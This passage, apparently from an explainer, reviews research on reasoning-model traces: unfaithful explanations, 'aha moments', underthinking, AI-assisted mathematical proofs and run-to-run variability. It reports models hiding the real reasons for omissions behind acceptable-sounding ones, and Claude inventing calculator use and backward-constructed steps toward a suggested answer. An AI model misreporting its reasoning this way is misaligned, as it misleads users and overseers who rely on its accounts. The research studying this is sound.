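| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 8% | 14% | 1% |

The sentences planted in the traces changed most of the answers, so the models were using their traces. But they usually gave some other reason for the omission, such as wanting scientists from a range of fields. Qwen3-235B admitted the plausible reasons about four times as often as the extreme ones, even though both were in the same part of its trace. Training that rewards acceptable-sounding answers might explain that difference, whereas an inability to find the real reason would not.

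Other experiments suggest that much of a trace has little effect. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps that reasoning models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal influence on their answers. This is compatible with what Hao and colleagues found, because a sentence ruling out Einstein determines what goes on the list, while removing one of several checks on a calculation may change nothing, whether a model or a person is doing the checking.

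### People also misreport their reasons

Psychologists have found similar gaps in people between what causes their choices and how they explain them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

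In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to name Tide. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

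Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, rather than by observing their own thinking. In one experiment, they gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. Removing it made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. Those who had read it apparently learned no more about its influence than they could have guessed.

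Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 fits this pattern, because it describes carrying, the method most people would guess. But the human evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that people might explain their thinking better if they paid attention to it as it happened. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical reading of the stockings study is wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about.

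The causes of misreporting may also differ between people and models. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn argue that people more often fail to know themselves because much of the mind is inaccessible than because they try to block out unwanted thoughts. In the experiment with planted sentences, the real reason was written in the model's trace, and how often the model reported it depended heavily on how acceptable that reason was.

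The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, Claude after adding, and the other models after leaving out Einstein. A reasoning trace, like thinking aloud, comes before the answer, so it is a better place to start investigating what a model did than an explanation the model gives afterwards. The trace may be incomplete, but a later explanation may leave out even the reasons the trace contains.

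### Comparing models with brain recordings

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with 32 people who learned new video games in a brain scanner. The games used coloured squares with no labels, so players had to discover which objects to collect, push or avoid. Eight models received the same information as text, along with general hints about how such games work, but were not trained on the games.

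The models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. On a measure of the difference between the models' and people's distributions of step counts, where 0 means no difference, the closest model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored 0.28, while two programs that learned the games from scratch by reinforcement learning scored more than 3. The resemblance was weaker after the first win. People then needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88, mainly because some of them repeated their whole winning route, including the detours. The models also solved 11% to 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for people.

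To compare the models with the brain scans, the researchers showed each model what a person had seen at each moment of a game and recorded its internal activity before it wrote anything. They then used that activity to predict the brain signal. In simplified form, the prediction is

brain signal = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + ...

where each a is the activity of one part of the model, and the researchers choose each weight w to fit some of the brain recordings. The test is how well the equation predicts the remaining recordings.

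The best correlations, in visual areas of the brain, were about 0.07 to 0.10, so the model accounted for at most about 1% of the variation in the signal. Brain scans are noisy, and Botos and colleagues point out that studies of people listening to stories report similar correlations. The correlations for the reinforcement learning programs stayed below 0.015 in the same areas.

A correlation like this can arise without any similarity in how the model and the brain work. When an enemy approaches in the game, activity changes in both, so activity in one helps predict activity in the other, even if they process the enemy's approach differently.

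Further tests suggest that the match in the game study was of this kind. The match barely changed when the researchers removed most of the hints or cut the model's record of earlier play to a tenth of its length. The researchers also recorded the models' activity before the models had begun to reason. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match reflects how the models represent the state of the game, not how they plan or learn. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted brain activity best, but a different model played most like humans.

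Even a modest match may disappear under stricter tests. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) reanalysed recordings of brain activity during language comprehension. In 196 of 414 comparisons, a language model's activity improved on a simple baseline. But none of these results beat all the stricter controls, which included random numbers and the model's own activity shifted in time. The method can detect real similarity, since it found a match between repeated brain recordings in one dataset. In another dataset, however, it found no match between different people. The method is deliberately strict, and Jia does not claim that models and brains can never align.

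Untrained networks provide another reason for caution. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) notes that several studies found that untrained language models, whose connections are random, still predict brain activity better than chance. In the game study, trained models did more than six times as well as untrained copies, but training may have added shared information rather than a shared way of processing it. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) favours that kind of explanation for language. It found that models reliably predict brain activity across several languages, but that this provides little evidence about shared computation.

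*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) provides some evidence that what models and brains share is useful for language. Language models trained to predict brain activity badly, while still predicting text well, became worse at tasks involving grammar and meaning. What they share could still be information rather than a way of computing, because removing a model's information about grammar would harm both its performance on those tasks and its ability to predict brain activity.

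### What a leap in the text can hide

A model can take a reasoning step internally without writing it down. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without mentioning Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active as the model produced this answer, and when they replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had used Texas as an intermediate step, although a direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the answer.

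In a less obvious example of the same thing, Claude was given the case of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. These are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never named preeclampsia, but features for it were active in the network. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of another condition represented in the network.

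A model can also write out orderly steps for an answer it guessed. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. Claude claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers saw no sign of calculation in the network. They then told it that someone had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the network worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. In its written steps, Claude presented 0.8 as the cosine and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4.

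On a problem Claude could solve, which required the square root of 0.64, its written steps did reflect its computation. When the researchers varied the answer they suggested for each problem, Claude's steps on the cosine problem led to whatever answer they gave, while on the square root problem it sometimes second-guessed itself but always reached the correct answer. This test requires no access to the network's internals, so anyone who suspects that a model is guessing despite its neat reasoning can try it.

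A visible change of mind can also mislead. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research on "Reasoning Theater", in which models kept writing out their reasoning after their internal activity showed that they had settled on an answer early. If a model writes "Wait" after that point, a reader may think that it is still deciding. Researchers can separately study whether such shifts ever improve the answer by comparing results.

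## Do models make sudden leaps, and do the leaps help?

In 2025, researchers at DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero sometimes stopped partway through a problem, wrote something like "Wait... let's re-evaluate", and tried a different approach. They called this an "aha moment", and it seemed to show that a model could notice its own mistakes without help. The wording alone is weak evidence of that, since the base model already wrote "Aha!" before it was trained to become R1-Zero. Switching helps only if the new approach works better than the old one, and in experiments it often doesn't. Models also abandon good ideas. Yet in 2026, models made mathematical discoveries that experts had missed, sometimes by connecting ideas that people had not connected.

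### Testing for aha moments

To find out whether shifts help, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, saved copies of a model at regular intervals during reinforcement learning and gave every copy the same problems. By their definition, a copy has an aha moment on a problem if it meets three conditions:

- Every earlier copy nearly always failed the problem.
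- Earlier copies rarely changed approach on it.
- This copy is right more often when it changes approach than it is overall.

In symbols, the third condition is

P(right | shift) − P(right) > δ

where δ is a threshold that the researchers choose. Suppose the first nine copies never solve a certain crossword clue and never change approach on it. The tenth copy solves it in two of eight attempts, and those are the only two in which it changes approach. It is right 100% of the time when it shifts and 25% of the time overall, so it has had an aha moment.

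This compares stages of training, whereas psychologists use "insight" to mean something that happens during a single attempt. The third condition also shows only that shifts and right answers occur together, so a copy could meet it even if the shifts did not produce the right answers.

The main model was a version of Qwen with only 1.5 billion parameters. It worked on cryptic crossword clues, competition mathematics, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, worked only on the mathematics. The models produced more than a million traces, and GPT-4o marked the ones in which the model changed approach. Its labels agreed well with those of human judges.

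Shifts appeared in about 6% of traces, and aha moments as defined above in less than 2%. The main model's traces were right 2.6% of the time with a shift and 16.4% without one, but this comparison is misleading because more than four-fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. The results for each task are more informative.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift |
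|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

In mathematics, all three models did much worse when they shifted. On crosswords, the small Qwen did better when it shifted, but that happened in only about a thousand of its 83,200 attempts. When the researchers allowed for differences in clue and temperature, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

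Shifts may accompany wrong answers without causing them. A hard problem, for example, can lead a model both to change approach and to get the answer wrong. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro allowed for differences between problems and temperatures, the small Qwen's gap in mathematics fell from 18 percentage points to 8. Even the remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model is probably more likely to shift when its attempt has already gone wrong.

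The models were also small, and reinforcement learning improved them by at most about eight points. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran some tests on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but give conflicting figures for how often these models shifted. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure is 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

### Telling a model to think again

In another experiment, the researchers prompted the model to reconsider after it had answered, by running it again with the added instruction "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The small Qwen's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in mathematics, but by only half a percentage point on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour. In mathematics, for every two answers the second attempt corrected, it changed about one from right to wrong.

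This is consistent with the first result because the model's own shifts came disproportionately in attempts that were going badly, while the instruction applied to every attempt. The instruction helped most when the model was uncertain, as measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens. The model's own shifts did not reliably help even when it was uncertain.

The model may have improved without understanding the instruction as a person would. Kambhampati's working hypothesis, described in Quanta Magazine, is that reasoning models retrieve and combine material that resembles their training text. On this view, a phrase like "aha" can help by making useful text more likely to follow, without anything like a realisation. The same essay cites an experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of written reasoning.

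### Finding a better answer and losing it

Newer models do change their answers for the better. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 400 rebus puzzles to eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. In a rebus, pictures or the arrangement of words stand for a phrase. For example, STAND written above the letter I means "I understand". A solver who reads only the words gets "stand I", and has to realise that the position of the I is also a clue.

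Guo and colleagues scored each stage of a model's reasoning on whether its current answer was right, whether it had found the relevant clues, and whether the clues supported the answer. This let them detect progress before the model reached the right answer. A model that noticed that the I was under STAND but still answered "I stand" would get some credit for finding the clue.

Every model's final answers were more accurate than its first ones. The gain ranged from 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 11.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and replaced 5.9% of its right ones with wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%. Nearly all of its corrections came with a real reinterpretation of the clues. In the other models, that share ranged from about half to all.

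These comparisons are a fairer test of shifts than the earlier ones because they use a model's answers from before and after a shift in the same attempt, and a hard puzzle lowers the accuracy of both.

But models often dropped a better interpretation after reaching it. GPT-5.5 did so 7.7% of the time and ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro 60.2% of the time. Even when a model pointed out a conflict between its answer and the clues, it made no effective revision afterwards in 33% to 67% of those traces, depending on the model.

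The differences between models may partly reflect what their developers disclose. Recorded traces averaged about 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol and more than 19,000 for Kimi K3. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning, so the traces from those companies were probably summaries. A summary would leave out many abandoned ideas, which could make GPT-5.5 look better at sticking with its ideas than it is.

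Many mistakes also came from misreading the picture rather than from a lack of insight, and reinterpreting a clue doesn't help a model that has misread it. When Guo and colleagues told three models what was in each picture, accuracy rose by 10 to 16 points. An additional hint about the kind of trick involved changed it by between −2 and +5 points.

### Switching too soon

A model can also abandon an approach too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition problem whose equations resemble those of two ellipses. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, identified the resemblance at once and began a method that would have solved the problem. It abandoned the method after 411 tokens, moved through 24 other lines of thought over the next 7,270 tokens, and then gave a guess that its work did not support.

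The researchers measure this waste, which they call underthinking, as

1 − (tokens up to the end of the first promising thought ÷ all tokens)

For this attempt, the score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. If a wrong answer contains no promising thought, the model had none to abandon, so the score is 0.

On one set of competition problems, models of this kind wrote more than three times as much when they got the answer wrong as when they got it right, and they switched approach about five times as often. They also switched more on harder problems, so difficulty may again explain part of the link between switching and error.

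Wang and colleagues also report that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one thought that could have led to the right one. This figure is probably too high. The language models that judged the thoughts were given the correct answer, which makes a thought look more promising. They also approved about 18% of the thoughts that were wrong. If these errors were independent, a trace with six wrong thoughts would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that the models approved.

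Experiments that reduce switching provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues made QwQ less likely to write words such as "alternatively", and its accuracy rose on all their test sets. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, intervened more selectively. A second model rated each idea the first model left. If the rating was high, the software returned the first model to that point and prompted it to explore the idea further. On the 2025 edition of a well-known American competition, the accuracy of the full QwQ-32B rose from 63.3% to 73.3%.

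Some of this gain came from the second model, which supplied a judgement that the first had failed to make. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues say they averaged 32 attempts at each problem, but every SmartSwitch score on their two 30-problem competitions corresponds to a whole number of problems solved. Averages would be unlikely to do that, so the scores may come from fewer attempts.

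### Searching without a system

Even a model that gives each idea enough time may search badly. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) defines a systematic search as one that makes only legal moves, reaches a solution, and includes only steps that either lead to a solution or rule something out. The paper found that reasoning models often fail to meet this standard.

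In one example, models had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, which can be done with 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a solution, but only after repeatedly trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19. QwQ-32B alternated between two failing ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. The researchers suggest that models lack an explicit record of what they have tried and tend to detect only recent repetition.

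Lu and colleagues use a simple model to show why this matters more on larger problems. Imagine a solver exploring a path that keeps forking. At each fork, the solver considers both branches with probability q and overlooks one of them otherwise. If the solutions are d forks deep and there are m of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With four solutions and q = 0.95, the solver succeeds 99.9% of the time when d is 5, 85% when d is 20, and 29% when d is 50. Real oversights are less regular, but the calculation shows how a model can look almost perfect in tests on small problems and then fail on large ones.

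### How this compares with people

People also search incompletely. In the think-aloud study of the Game of 24, nearly half of those who failed problems that required division had never tried dividing. Psychologists call it fixation when a familiar approach keeps people from seeing a better one. In an experiment by Abraham Luchins, people solved problems about measuring out water with three jars. After several problems that needed the same long method, many kept using it even when a much shorter one would have worked.

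Guo and colleagues found something similar in models. They took cases in which Qwen 3.8 Max had detected a conflict with its wrong answer, then let it continue with either its earlier reasoning or just the puzzle and a standard statement of the evidence and the conflict. It kept the wrong answer 48% of the time with its earlier reasoning and 9% of the time without it. Qwen 3.7 Plus showed the same pattern, so the earlier reasoning seems to have made both models more likely to keep a wrong answer.

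Removing that text rarely led to the right answer, however, because the model still had to find a better idea. Qwen 3.8 Max reached the right answer 16% of the time without its earlier reasoning and 11% with it. Starting fresh also led to more mistakes in cases where the model had been right.

A model can both switch approaches too soon and fixate, although these look like opposite failures. It may try many approaches and still return to the answer it wrote first. Zhang and colleagues compare switching too soon to the way anxious people give up on promising ideas because they expect to fail. The comparison describes the behaviour well, but a model may switch for quite different reasons, such as having learned that "alternatively" often appears in successful reasoning.

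Human insight typically follows an impasse, but many shifts in models' reasoning do not. In one DeepSeek-R1 trace that Zhang and colleagues examined, the model went through 74 thoughts of around 150 tokens each, too short to exhaust most ideas. A model could also restructure a problem internally without writing "wait" or announcing a new plan, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that their method would miss this.

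### The unit distance problem

The strongest evidence that models can make useful leaps comes from research mathematics. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid works well because some distances occur in several directions. For example, moving 8 steps across and 1 up covers the same distance as moving 7 across and 4 up, since 8² + 1² = 7² + 4² = 65. If we shrink the grid so that this distance becomes 1, each point far enough from the edges has 16 others exactly one unit away.

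Erdős got slightly more than n pairs by choosing the distance well, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed δ above zero, he thought, the number of pairs would be less than n^(1+δ) once n was large enough. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the model's proof, in which δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed positive δ, however small, is enough to refute the conjecture.

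The grid belongs to a system of numbers called the Gaussian integers, and mathematicians know many related systems, called number fields. The obvious way to extend Erdős's method is to choose one number field and take more and more points from it. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated number fields.

Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, says people were unlikely to think of this because, with the obvious method, every number field gives essentially the same result as Erdős's grid. Nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better. The problem resembles the insight problems in which people feel they are making little progress until just before they find the solution. A person who judged each approach by its early progress would have had good reason to give up on this one.

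Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields of limited complexity. He also thought of letting the complexity grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a lot of time. Thomas Bloom lists what a mathematician would have needed: time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, faith in number fields, and knowledge of a specialised theory about them. Each is fairly ordinary, but few people would have had all four.

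Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure the size of such a leap. Imagine giving an expert hints until they can complete the proof. The difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert then needs. The first term is 2^k because an expert without hints could try every possible sequence of that length. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, since the only alternative is to look for a proof, though Gowers would count it as more because so few people expected the conjecture to be false. Another useful hint would be to try number fields of increasing complexity.

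Gowers guesses that the hints for this proof would be fairly short in total, because many of the ideas were already in the literature. The hints for a famous human proof of a related conjecture would probably be much longer. On this measure, the model made a real leap, but a shorter one than the best human mathematicians have made.

Arul Shankar reports that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample and moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics. When it reached the crucial idea, it stopped switching and worked out the proof methodically. This differs from the aimless switching seen in smaller models. Shankar calls the proof very "human" and thinks models can have original ideas.

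Outsiders can't fully check this description. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI released only a summary of the reasoning, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Rewriting could easily make a search look more purposeful than it was. Gowers also suggests that a lot of further thinking may lie behind each step the model writes.

A second system later reached the same central idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a group of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that worked on the problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system recorded partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used them to choose what to try next. Its 22-page draft has the same overall structure as OpenAI's proof. This suggests that a long search that keeps a record of earlier attempts can replace a single sudden insight. But the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false. If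 their instructions revealed this, the agents had one of the most valuable hints from the start.

### New ideas, new connections or brute force?

The unit distance proof combined known methods in an unexpected way, and mathematicians have described another major result of 2026 similarly. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof revealed hidden connections between old concepts. Mathematicians had long expected that any proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn, who helped develop some of the techniques the proof uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

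In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on a related question about prime numbers. James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", and that the result seemed to provide one. But the line between a new idea and a new combination of old ones is not sharp. Shankar calls the key idea of the unit distance proof original, while others stress how much of it was already known.

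In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. This proof is much harder to assess for leaps. Alpöge released no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The check shows that the proof is correct, but not which steps made it possible. Soon after the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge has said that most of the material is probably unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

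Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, likens Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. Zador, who is not a mathematician, adds that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. The comparison is plausible, but the proof's length is weak evidence for it, because a long proof may contain a brilliant idea among millions of routine lines, and an extensive search can end in a short proof.

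Leaps can also be hard to spot in ordinary papers. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points out that human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. After an AI has polished the text, the hard steps can look as easy as the routine ones, so readers have to work out for themselves which step was the leap.

Human beliefs also affect how surprising a discovery seems. No contributor to the *Remarks* disputes that the unit distance proof was impressive, but Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same group of experts could have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time if they had looked for one. They had no particular reason to look. Quanta Magazine suggests that mathematicians struggled to find another object partly because an influential 1996 paper had wrongly asserted that it couldn't exist. A model that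 tests a possibility that experts consider unlikely can therefore surprise them even if it reasons in ways they would recognize.

Successful leaps also attract more attention than failed ones. Daniel Litt observes that the best independent AI mathematics has come from models going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a mathematician usually concentrates on a few. Tao warns that companies announce successes but not failures and often don't say how many attempts they made. Without those numbers, an observer can't tell whether a model's bold ideas work half the time or once in a thousand tries.

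Controlled tests avoid this problem. Tao describes one, First Proof, in which mathematicians supplied ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts judged four AI systems' answers. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

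## How much does a model's behaviour vary when a task is repeated?

A model given the same task twice usually writes something different the second time, and on a task it finds hard, it may succeed once and fail once. This makes a single run difficult to predict, even for someone who knows the model well. It is often much easier to predict how many runs out of 1,000 will fail.

### Chance, wording and early choices

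Some of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens at temperatures above zero. Most of these choices hardly matter, but each token depends on the ones before it, so an early choice can determine which method the model tries. An agent's choices can also change its environment. If it edits a file in one run and deletes it in another, its next command runs on a different set of files.

Small changes in wording can also make a model's behaviour vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, much as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". Some models were much more sensitive to this than others. Most models coped well when the researchers made the models' tools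 fail, even though that seems a more serious problem than a rephrased request.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, and this can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds this back to 1,230, and the same thing happens when it adds another 4. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238 and rounds this to 1,240.

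The order in which a network adds numbers can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

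When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change made the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. But batch size doesn't always affect the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose answer changed from the 58th token onwards in a batch of eight, but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128.

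Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so both versions were right. Different wording doesn't always change the result, but it is more likely to when a model reasons at length. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, two runs produced the same text until the next word could be "know" or "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

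On a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation (typical distance from the average) across the 12 combinations was about 9 percentage points for one small reasoning model's accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. For a Qwen model without reasoning, the figures were under 2 points and about 200 tokens, though its answers also had a much lower length limit. When the researchers stored numbers with 32 binary digits instead of 16, the variation on these problems disappeared.

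Even two number formats of the same size can give different results. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) switched six small models between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and test. People who use a model online usually can't choose the number format or the batch size, and Rabanser and colleagues note that users can't set the temperature of reasoning models either.

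### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Variation matters most when it affects whether the model succeeds. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency between runs. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the model's tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is its tendency to do different things in different runs. The share of error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence:

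error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

If each attempt either passes or fails, and a model fails a question with probability f, then bias² is f², variance is f × (1 − f), and they add up to f. The researchers average each quantity over all the questions before dividing.

Suppose two models each attempt the same ten questions many times. Model A always fails the same three and passes the other seven. Model B fails each question 30% of the time. Both have an error of 0.3, but A's errors are the same on every attempt, while B's vary. The last row of the table shows the result if B improves and fails each question only 10% of the time.

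| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| B after improving | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

B has become more reliable, and both its bias and its variance have fallen, yet its error-incoherence has risen. On pass-or-fail tasks, error-incoherence is the probability that the model would succeed if it retried a question it had failed. That probability is zero for A, and for B it rose from 70% to 90% with the improvement. Despite the name, high error-incoherence means that failures are hard to reproduce, not that there are many of them.

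### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems from GitHub, and questions about safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On the science and general knowledge questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variation in those results comes from wording, not just random sampling.

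Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors were much less consistent in the longer one.

This result is unlikely to be a by-product of the formula. On the software problems, error also tended to rise with the number of actions. If the only change had been that every test failed more often, error-incoherence would have fallen, just as it rose when B failed less often. But the result doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may write more in a run that has already gone wrong. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Length may therefore be more useful for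 predicting erratic mistakes than for explaining them.

On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty.

Hägele and colleagues also trained tiny networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the target, but their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error), so variance made up a greater share of the error that remained. The researchers conclude that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

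### Critics and replies

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the measure ignores how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a far smaller bias would have an incoherence score close to 1, even though it rarely fails. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. The post argues that readers will take "incoherent" in its everyday sense and wrongly conclude that a model with a high score can't pursue a goal effectively.

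The paper's authors partly agreed in replies to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. They accepted that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and apologised for sloppy writing in a blog post about the paper. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

The critic said that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments. One of the paper's authors replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three main settings. But one of those settings used the tiny networks, and the other was a survey in which 11 people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence or coherence. The only setting that tested language models gave mixed results, so the critic is right that the evidence about size is weak. The critic did not dispute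 the finding about longer reasoning.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a different objection, that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears, and giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. The author expects these changes to fix most failures but has not tested this. An agent that fails because its priorities are wrong will probably make the same choice each time, so the formula would already count most of that error as bias.

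### Newer models

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure without the awkward property that reliability can make a model look worse. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. When model B's failure rate falls from 30% to 10%, its consistency rises from 0.16 to 0.64.

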